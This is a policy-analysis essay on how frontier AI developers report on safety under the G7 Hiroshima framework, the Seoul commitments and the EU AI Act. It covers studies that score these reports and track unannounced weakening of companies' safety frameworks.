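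Long answers can also disclose very little. Question 2.c asked when and how companies test in secure environments. OpenAI replied that it uses environments "which meet high security standards", particularly for unreleased models, sensitive data and controlled attack exercises, and that it secures them according to its own internal standards. It mentioned restricted access, logging and monitoring, which almost any large software company could truthfully claim to use. It did not name the standards or say whether anyone outside the company has tested these environments.

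Thirty-three of Anthropic's 39 answers consist of little more than a reference to its own web pages. The other six are more informative. Anthropic wrote that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and that it has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats. It also wrote that it publishes a model card or system card, or an addendum to one, with each model release. Anyone can check that claim by listing the releases and looking for the documents, which makes it easier to test than most of the claims in OpenAI's answers, which are three times as long.

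The pages that companies link to in their reports change over time. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, which many of its answers link to, now discusses how the company complies with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI passed in September 2025, five months after Anthropic filed its report. A reader would need an archived copy to find out what Anthropic said there in April 2025, and the report would not show whether the company had since dropped a safeguard.

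Linking to a company web page still has advantages. Anthropic uses the same page for the Hiroshima Code, the Seoul commitments and a separate Seoul business pledge, so it does not have to maintain several descriptions of one practice that may become inconsistent. A page that the company keeps current is also more useful to a customer than a year-old form, but someone checking whether the company kept its word needs the old text too. A company could satisfy both by pasting the relevant paragraph into its answer and adding the link.

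The lengths of the reports give some idea of how much companies chose to write, although the page counts include the questions. Length is a poor measure of how much a reader can learn about frontier models. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 23 for Amazon and 10 for Anthropic. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, filed 22 pages. TELUS Digital filed 43, the second-longest report of the round, even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

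### Who studied the reports, and whom they missed

Researchers have examined the reports in larger numbers, though none of them could look behind the answers at the companies' internal records.

The OECD published the first of two studies, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025, synthesising the 20 reports it had by then. For the second, the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese companies, along with four American firms, and afterwards held a consultation meeting. Both studies covered only organisations that had chosen to report, so they could show what was awkward about the form but not why other companies had stayed away.

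Bogen and colleagues tried to fill this gap in January 2026. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed practitioners, civil society representatives and people who had helped design the framework. They sought out people who knew little about the framework and organisations that knew it well but had not reported.

| Study | Evidence | Main gap |
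|---|---|---|
| OECD, September 2025 | 20 reports | Participants only, and too early for Amazon |
| University of Tokyo | 11 interviews and a consultation | Participants only, mainly Japanese |
| Bogen and colleagues, January 2026 | 24 reports, 110 survey responses, interviews | Survey respondents not a representative sample |
| OECD staff, November and December 2026 | 31 reports under version 2.0 | Participants only |

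The reviewers recruited the survey's 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. This is a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for AI companies or policymakers in general. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Awareness is probably lower in the wider industry, since people who read AI policy mailing lists are more likely than most to have come across a G7 questionnaire.

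Brookings has received funding from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one reviewer later took a job at Amazon. Brookings disclosed both facts, but they are another reason for caution. The review's sharpest criticism is of companies that have plenty of resources but give little detail, so it is hard to argue that the review flattered the donors. Its passages on how much companies benefit from reporting might warrant more suspicion.

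The OECD has its own interest in the outcome, because it runs the framework whose results it analyses. In a blog post about its study of the 20 reports, the OECD saw signs of "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency in AI governance". Twenty voluntary reports cannot show such a shift, because several of the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had published safety policies before the framework existed, and companies that did not want to be transparent did not appear in the sample.

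The OECD's more specific findings are easier to accept. According to its press release, which Reuters carried as *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), few organisations beyond some large firms use technical means of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks and cryptographic signatures. Companies have little reason to understate such work in a public report, so a finding of low use is more credible than a finding of high use would be.

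Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, highlighted another result, that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of what they report under a voluntary scheme may therefore be work that a law already pushes them to do. A year-on-year increase in reported safeguards would then be weak evidence of the Hiroshima framework's effect.

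### Why the answers are hard to compare

The 24 organisations differed in what they reported on. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models and ten mixed the two. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and ten took a mixed or different approach. If one company describes how it tests a particular model and its competitor describes a company-wide testing policy, a reader cannot tell which tests more thoroughly.

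The companies made the same complaint to OECD staff, and some had not known which perspective to take. Hersey also attributes part of the wide variation to the unstructured form.

The reviewers sorted the reports into three groups by their use of links:

- Some organisations answered the question and linked to further detail.
- Some linked to a page in place of an answer.
- Some wrote nearly everything in the report itself and linked to very little.

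Larger firms tended to rely more on links, since they already had many public documents to link to. OpenAI's 2025 report mostly used links for further detail, while Anthropic's is a very clear case of using links in place of answers. About a third of organisations also referred readers back to their own earlier answers. For example, OpenAI's response to question 1.f, on outside experts, pointed to its answer on testing.

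Some developers of large models gave less detail than much smaller firms, even though they have the most staff to write answers and the most to report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that competition and exposure to regulation shape what these companies disclose, which seems right. A precise answer from a frontier developer could help a competitor, a plaintiff's lawyer or an attacker, while a vague one carries very little risk. A ten-person consultancy has fewer secrets, and it may win a client by looking thorough.

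Many small firms described their risk assessments and technical tests at length but had little to report about who is in charge of what. Some mixed useful information with advertising for their own compliance services. Telecoms operators and IT service firms explained their committees and legal reviews carefully but wrote little about risks specific to frontier models.

### High-level answers and reported benefits

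Bogen and colleagues' central finding is that most answers "remained high-level and difficult to verify", including the relatively detailed ones. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan or are trying out. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. On privacy, they tended to confirm having a policy without explaining, for example, how they stop a model from revealing personal details that a user typed into it.

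The reviewers blame the form for some of this. Many of the questions in version 1 asked whether an organisation does something, which a company can answer truthfully in one word. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" to question 1.d, which asked only whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. A reader can't tell from those answers whether either company has ever changed a model because of an incident report.

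However, participants say that reporting helps them internally. Bogen and colleagues describe companies using the process to clarify responsibilities, find gaps, bring scattered policies together and get different departments to use the same terms. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also says that participants reported several internal benefits. These benefits are unsurprising, since someone who has to describe how the company responds to a security breach must first ask the security team, and may discover that the legal team has been working from a different plan.

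The evidence for these benefits is thin, however. It comes from participants, who have reason to describe their effort as worthwhile, and from bodies that want the framework to succeed. In their survey, Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether the process had encouraged changes to their internal policies ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), but the review gives no count of the replies. At most 24 organisations could have answered from experience. One example of a policy that a company rewrote because of question 4.d would be more persuasive than a general statement that reporting was useful.

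The benefits, if real, are also likely to be uneven. The reviewers think reporting may push organisations with less developed processes to improve them, while giving more experienced ones an occasion to reflect and coordinate. An organisation that has never written down who approves an AI system will learn something by doing so. A frontier developer that already has a safety framework, a system card for each model and a staff of policy specialists can complete the form mostly with existing material, as Anthropic did in 2025. Frontier developers may therefore gain the least from reporting, although they are the organisations governments most need information about.

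The claims of internal benefit and the criticism of vague answers can both be true. A company could conduct a frank internal review, find that nobody had tested its emergency shutdown procedure, repair the procedure, and then publish only that it "maintains robust incident response processes". The repair would make the world slightly safer, but the public report would be useless to an outsider. This is a respectable argument for encouraging companies to take part, but a poor one for treating their reports as monitoring, because no government could distinguish that company from one that published the same sentence without conducting a review.

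Customers might benefit more directly. A hospital or bank that compares suppliers' reports could also ask for evidence and write the answers into a contract, which would give the supplier a reason to be accurate that the OECD cannot provide. But the reviewers found that many deployers did not know about the framework or did not think it concerned them, so probably few customers do this yet.

### Should anyone score the reports?

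The University of Tokyo researchers proposed a system for ranking or scoring reports. According to Bogen and colleagues, interviewees raised objections to it and concerns about how to balance flexibility for companies against a standard format.

Organisations that would be scored are not neutral judges of the idea, because a low ranking would embarrass them. But there is also a good reason to object to scoring. Nobody checks the content of the reports, so a score would measure how well a company describes its safeguards. Companies would soon learn which phrases earn points. A developer that honestly reported that it had not yet implemented limits on its agents could rank below one that claimed to have every safeguard, even if neither had implemented those limits.

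Few readers will go through dozens of long reports alone. To help them, Bogen and colleagues propose filters for comparing companies of the same type and size, examples of good answers and a set of minimum expectations. They also list questions for judging whether an answer has substance, such as whether it covers the independence of safety teams from product teams and commercial pressure, or who must approve a high-risk decision. They would let civil society groups recognise companies that report well, which would be a mild form of scoring by outsiders.

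Researchers could score some facts without relying on how a company describes itself, such as whether it reported on time, whether its links still work and whether it published a system card for every release it claimed to cover. These scores would leave out most of what matters about safety, but they would reward accuracy that others can confirm rather than favorable wording.

### Early results from version 2.0

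The tick-boxes in version 2.0 have already made some answers easier to count. OECD staff based their November 2026 article on 31 reports from between June and September. The database also has 31 reports for those quarters, including those from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The new questions on AI agents have produced the most useful numbers so far. *Governing agentic AI*, an OECD article by Russo and Choi published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Some have a few research agents for internal use, while at least one has agent features across thousands of product releases. The uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

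Of these 26 organisations:

- 20 report specific practices for identifying risks from agents.
- 16 describe how they cover agents in risk management over a system's whole life.
- 8 describe risk assessments that take in the whole system as well as the model.

The last figure is the most important because an agent's risk depends heavily on what surrounds the model. A person can delete a foolish email if the model can only draft it, but if the same model has access to the company's mail server, customer records and payment system, the same mistake can send private data to thousands of people or move money. Testing the model alone would miss this difference. The eight organisations say they look at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to, the work it supports and the environment in which it runs.

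One of the OECD's examples comes from a firm with fewer than ten employees, which checks what each AI tool "could do without human action". A company therefore does not necessarily need a large safety department to assess a whole system.

The figures count what organisations describe, so some of the other 18 may assess more than the model without having mentioned it, and some of the eight may carry out their assessments less carefully than they suggest. An official could follow up with the 18. The first round's reports gave little basis for doing so, because version 1 had no question about agents.

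The figures also count every organisation equally, whether it is a frontier developer whose agents run on millions of computers or a consultancy with three agents of its own. The result is fairly reassuring if the eight organisations include all the frontier developers, but if they include none, most of the world's agents may run on systems that no organisation reported assessing as a whole. The totals do not identify the eight, but anyone can look up each frontier developer's answers in the public reports.

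These answers will be hard to compare with last year's because the questionnaire has changed. Sixteen organisations, probably including Google, have reported in both years. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a stable core of questions, with separate parts that the OECD could update, so that readers could follow changes over time. For most subjects, a proper comparison won't be possible until the same organisations have answered version 2.0 twice.

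The OECD's database doesn't show exactly when companies wrote their 2026 second- and third-quarter reports. These reports all have the publication date 2 October 2026, whereas reports from 2025 have individual dates. The database also gives each report's quarter, but not whether a company wrote a third-quarter report in July or in late September. If a frontier developer releases several models a year, its answers may describe a different model depending on when it wrote them.

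### Linking each safeguard to a risk

A better form would have companies connect each safeguard to the risk it is meant to reduce. Version 1 mostly separated the two, with one section on identifying risks and the next on managing them, and a company could fill both with long lists that weren't clearly related.

OpenAI's 2025 report lists eight broad areas of risk in answer to question 1.a, from attacks on public safety to unclear responsibilities when other companies build on its models. In answer to question 2.b, on how test results lead to action, OpenAI writes that findings often lead to refined instructions, retraining or safeguards in the product. A reader cannot match these measures to the eight areas or tell whether any area lacks a safeguard.

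OpenAI was much clearer about child sexual abuse material. It wrote that it removes such material from its training data and reports confirmed cases to the authorities. It also compares every image that users upload with known abuse images and runs a separate classifier to detect new ones. Because OpenAI names both the risk and the safeguards, someone who knows the subject can ask how many abuse images the classifier misses, or notice that a check on uploaded images does not cover text.

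A company could answer in this way for other severe risks. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, it would name the danger, its safeguards, the tests that showed they work and the remaining gaps. "We conduct red teaming" would not be enough, because red teaming finds problems but does not by itself fix them. Similarly, a company that ticks "logs of the agent's actions" in version 2.0 should also explain which harm the logs are meant to prevent, since reviewing logs a week after an agent makes a payment will not stop that payment.

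This would take longer to fill in, and it would make little sense for a preparatory school that uses a chatbot. The OECD could limit the requirement to organisations that train their own models and to risks they classify as severe. Frontier developers might also object that a public list of safeguards helps attackers. That concern is reasonable for a filter's technical details, but much less so for its existence, which anyone who has had a request refused already knows about.

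The answers would still be the company's own account. But if a developer says it relies on a particular classifier to block questions about biological weapons, an outside tester can try to get past it. A tester can do far less with a statement that the company takes a comprehensive approach to risk.

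## The Seoul commitments, which have no common reporting body

On 21 May 2024, nearly nine months before the Hiroshima framework launched, the British and Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. In these commitments, many frontier developers promised to publish which severe risks they would not accept from their models and which safeguards would prevent those risks.

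The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the first 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government added more organisations to its official page on 7 February 2025. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes four newcomers (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA), which brings the total to 20.

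### What the companies promised

Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the commitments, a company should use it to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples
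- describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds
- explain what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway

In the fourth numbered paragraph, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds. This is firmer than anything in the Hiroshima Code's 11 actions. Each company sets its own thresholds, but under the commitments it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

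The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld information with trusted parties such as their home government, "as appropriate". In practice, each company decides what is disproportionate or appropriate.

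The two governments assigned no one to collect the frameworks, assess them or track missed deadlines. A signatory could keep its promise by publishing its framework on its own website. An earlier agreement had already given some reason to worry about this. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet done so. The responsible British ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

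### Who published on time

Outsiders took over the monitoring. METR, the nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's o1 model, listed who had published and who had not. The most complete set of dates comes from Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Together they show what the 20 signatories did:

- Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023) and Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) had frameworks before the Seoul summit.
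- Naver and Magic published in the summer of 2024.
- Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published between 3 and 9 February 2025.
- xAI had only a draft on 10 February and published its final version on 20 August.
- Cohere published on 11 February and NVIDIA on 17 February.
- IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI published nothing.

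Cohere was only a day late. NVIDIA was a week late, but the UK government had added it to the list only ten days earlier. xAI took six months longer than it had promised. The six companies that published nothing are a bigger problem, especially since Zhu still counted only twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026. Three of the six are Chinese, and no Chinese signatory has yet published a framework. Mistral has also not delivered the Hiroshima report it pledged.

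The deadline does seem to have influenced some companies. Four large developers published in the week before the Paris summit, although no one could have penalized them for missing it. The fixed date, the public list of signatories and the presence of ministers at the summit probably helped.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored the twelve frameworks against a standard taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

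The researchers wrote 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, each criterion with its own checklist. To do well on risk tolerance, for example, a company must state the most harm it is willing to accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from a biological weapon. The researchers gave each company one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% (no mention) through 50% (moderately addressed, with important gaps) to 100%. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

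Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The "best of all" column in this table shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any developer had written for each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest scorer | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
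| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The frameworks were weakest in these areas:

- Nine of the twelve developers scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and no one scored above 10%.
- All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept in terms an outsider could check.
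- The median score was 6% for safeguards against losing control of a model.
- Seven scored 0% on internal audit.
- All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

These percentages look worse than they are, because they compare the developers with industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and because the Seoul signatories never promised internal audits. But the last item matters a great deal for verification. OpenAI said in its Hiroshima report that METR and Apollo Research had tested o1, but that statement is weaker evidence if a developer can stop its testers from publishing their findings, and none of the twelve frameworks rules that out.

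The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has found similar gaps. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) described the frameworks of xAI and Meta as limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute wrote that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

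### Changes that developers did not announce

The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, and promised to explain any changes and their reasons "through public updates". Zhu tested how well they have done this:

1. He collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that he could find, some of them from the Internet Archive, along with whatever the developer had published about each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post.
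2. He split the older version into individual commitments and looked for each one in the newer version.
3. He counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its threshold, who has to act, how firmly the company is bound, what it discloses or what follows from a test result.
4. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

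Eight of the revisions Zhu traced came with an account from the developer. Those eight contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. The developers clearly announced 140 of the changes (36%). For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the commitment. They did not mention the remaining 118 (30%). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu left those out of the percentages.

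Readers can miss it when a developer weakens a commitment. In its framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The next version dropped this promise and kept only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve numbered items in the changelog mentioned the change. OpenAI released this version on 15 April 2025, the same day its first Hiroshima report appeared with several paragraphs about its work with outside testers.

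Meta narrowed the scope of its framework without changing the version number. In February 2025, version 1.1 covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is also how the Seoul signatories define frontier AI. By 28 March, Meta had replaced the file with one that omitted the words "match or". The framework would no longer cover a Meta model that only equalled its best competitor. Zhu found eight other files that developers had replaced in this way, but the differences were mostly trivial, such as a corrected surname.

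Across all twelve revisions he traced, including xAI's, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to announce 70% of these changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. They left the two kinds of change unmentioned at similar rates (33% and 30%), so most of the gap comes from vague announcements.

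These numbers are tentative. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models helped with the first pass and ran the reliability checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that developers did not mention at all fell from 53% to 30%, while the share they did not clearly announce fell only from 67% to 64%, so the second figure is more reliable. The individual examples don't depend on the coding, since anyone can compare the two texts.

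### Promises that developers have weakened

Seven of the twelve developers have published more than one labelled version of their framework, and all seven have weakened at least one promise. The table gives an example from each. The examples come from passages Zhu quotes and from the comparison of xAI's versions by Stelling and colleagues.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version | Announced? |
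|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Have outside red teams test its safeguards | May give outside red teams unredacted documents | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | Faster than "historical rates" | Partly: said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
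| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Partly: "adjusting" the interval |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if required security is not in place | Delay only while it has a significant lead | Yes |
| Meta, April 2026 | Not release a model at the "high" risk threshold | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes |
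| Naver, July 2026 | Aim to evaluate models every three months | Evaluations before and after launch | Yes |

The other five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have not published a second version, but that doesn't make their promises more reliable. Amazon's framework, for example, dates from February 2025 and may be out of date.

Anthropic's change is the most consequential in the table. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised unconditionally to pause training of any model above a certain level of capability until it had met a matching security standard. Under version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, it commits to delaying development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also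 separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry and introduced risk reports every three to six months.

In the announcement that Zhu quotes, Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were difficult "but still achievable in the current environment". It preferred to make the change before its models reached the higher capability levels in its policy, and argued that the whole industry needs to address some of the risks together. This argument has some force, because if one developer stops and its competitors don't, someone will still build the dangerous model, and the developer that stopped will have less influence over how it is built.

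But under the new policy, Anthropic's promise to wait ends when a competitor catches up, which is when it will be most tempted to compromise on safety. Other developers have adopted similar clauses. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous system without them, and Google DeepMind may take competitors' models into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If every developer's caution depends on everyone else's, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their own policies. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that Anthropic reverse part of the rewrite.

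The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The signatories committed not to build a model whose risks they cannot control, and they made no exception for a company that has lost its lead. Anthropic could answer that the signatories expected their approaches to evolve, and that it explained its reasons publicly, as they had promised to do. Its critics could reply that a company may change how it keeps a promise but must still keep it. The two governments appointed nobody to settle this dispute over what the commitments mean.

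Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words, but Zhu found that it omits 27 of the 86 material changes. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five other revisions but not for version 3.0, the largest.

### Seoul and Hiroshima compared

The Seoul commitments cover less than the Hiroshima Code, but they focus more on what governments most need to know about frontier developers. They do not mention copyright and only briefly mention labelling AI-generated content. Companies do have to describe the point at which they would stop. The OECD has since moved in the same direction. Question 1.A in version 2.0 of its form, on when severe risks become unreasonable, closely resembles the Seoul paragraph on thresholds.

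The Seoul commitments also cover companies that have not reported under the Hiroshima process. Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks but no Hiroshima report. G42 could not have filed one under the OECD's rules because it is based in Abu Dhabi.

The Seoul signatories have no common template, archive or renewal date. Every company chose its own headings and definitions, so Stelling and colleagues had to work through more than 100 pages and devise their own criteria before they could make any comparison. METR keeps the successive versions of Anthropic's policy, but Zhu had to reconstruct the history of the others from company websites and the Internet Archive. The OECD does better because it asks everyone the same questions and keeps last year's report next to this year's, although it has been lax about the annual renewal.

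### Can scorers replace a secretariat?

Unlike the OECD's Secretariat, which will not judge the substance of a report, Stelling and colleagues scored each developer on each criterion, making 780 judgments in all, and published their reasons. They could include a company without its permission, and no government could object to a low score.

But Stelling and colleagues also chose what to measure. They scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), while another scorer, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scores differ mainly because Stelling and colleagues counted only what a company promises in its framework, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered things like research and model documentation. SaferAI itself had counted all public documents in its first round of scores in 2024. Both methods are defensible, and a company can quote whichever result it prefers.

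A secretariat could settle on one set of criteria, but it would need agreement from the governments whose companies it graded. The criteria would probably be milder than SaferAI's.

The scorers also have some ties to the companies. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. METR keeps the public list of developers' safety policies and also offers to advise developers on them. Few people know enough about these documents to assess them, and developers turn to the same people for help.

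The more serious limit is that scorers see only public text. Sometimes that is enough to catch a broken promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained those limits. Outsiders could check this because the model and both versions of the framework were public. If xAI had skipped an internal safety test and written that it had passed, outsiders would have had no way to tell.

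A secretariat without access to company records would have the same problem, but it could still do useful clerical work that no scorer is obliged to continue, such as keeping a dated copy of every version. For example, the changelog of Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers four versions, but Zhu could not check its accuracy because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website. He proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can compare with the text. A secretariat could collect those lists along with the documents and leave the scoring to others, who would then be working from the same versions.

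## Reporting backed by law in the European Union and US states

Developers have only promised to meet the Seoul deadlines and keep their Hiroshima reports current, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires them to report on the risks of the most capable models they offer in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on these models through a department called the AI Office. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026.

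A company's duties under the EU's AI Act depend largely on how much computation it used to train a model. In an overview of the rules, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

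Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider") must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission of these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

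### A voluntary code for binding duties

The Act does not specify which tests are good enough or how many days a company has to report an accident. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, and published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is specific to models with systemic risk.

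The Act binds a company whether or not it signs the Code. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by doing what the Code describes. Other companies have to convince the AI Office by other means, which, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, involves more administrative work and less legal certainty. But Samwald and colleagues write that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could still find that a signatory has broken the law.

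### What a signatory sends to the AI Office

The company first sends the AI Office its safety framework. The framework must set out tiers of systemic risk, the safeguards each tier requires, and when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The company sends an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework or any update to it.

Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu's study of the Seoul frameworks showed how much a changelog can leave out, but the AI Office has both full versions and can compare them. At least once a year, the company must review whether it followed its framework and record any failures and the reasons for them.

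The second document is the model report, due by the time the company puts a model on the EU market. The copy of the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists its contents, which include:

- all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
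- the access and resources that internal testers and independent outside evaluators had
- every safeguard and its limitations
- a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The random examples help readers interpret a model's test scores. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered only 12% of questions about dangerous viruses correctly. If the examples show that the model mostly refused to answer, the low score reflects those refusals rather than how much the model knows, and someone who gets past them may find it far more capable.

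The rules on outside testing are also much stricter than a tick-box in the Hiroshima form. A company must explain why it chose its evaluators, or justify not using independent ones. It must also attach the evaluators' available reports, subject to confidentiality, while the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. These rules partly provide the independence that Stelling and colleagues found in none of the twelve Seoul frameworks.

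The AI Office does not approve models before release. A signatory acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. It then updates the report when something important changes and, for its most capable models, generally every six months. Some developers release models more often than every six months, but each new model needs its own report unless it is exempt.

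The third kind of document is the serious-incident report, which has the following deadlines:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

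A company must also report if it only suspects that its model was involved, as long as the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company must then provide an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of its resolution.

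The deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they may start weeks later for a company with poor monitoring than for one with good monitoring. Samwald and colleagues try to counter this by having signatories keep relevant records before anything goes wrong and look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media.

### What stays confidential

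Most of this information never reaches the public. EU law obliges the AI Office to protect business secrets, and signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from those summaries, along with anything whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

Companies keep secrets out of their Hiroshima reports because the OECD publishes everything they submit. The EU's AI Office promises confidentiality, so companies give it test results and unredacted policies. Its officials can therefore learn much that independent researchers and governments outside the EU cannot.

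The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter saw this as a reason for the AI Office to be more active internationally. In a statement hosted with the chapter by the Future of Life Institute, they argue that the Office will have "unique insights" and should work closely with other jurisdictions while respecting trade secrets. But officials could share general lessons much more easily than details of a particular company's failed test, and those details may be what another government most wants.

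### Who signed the Code

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 organisations that had signed all three chapters. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. The table compares the signatures with the two voluntary schemes.

| Developer | EU Code | Published Seoul framework | Hiroshima report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Full | Yes | Yes |
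| Google | Full | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Full | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Full | No | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Not listed | Yes | No |
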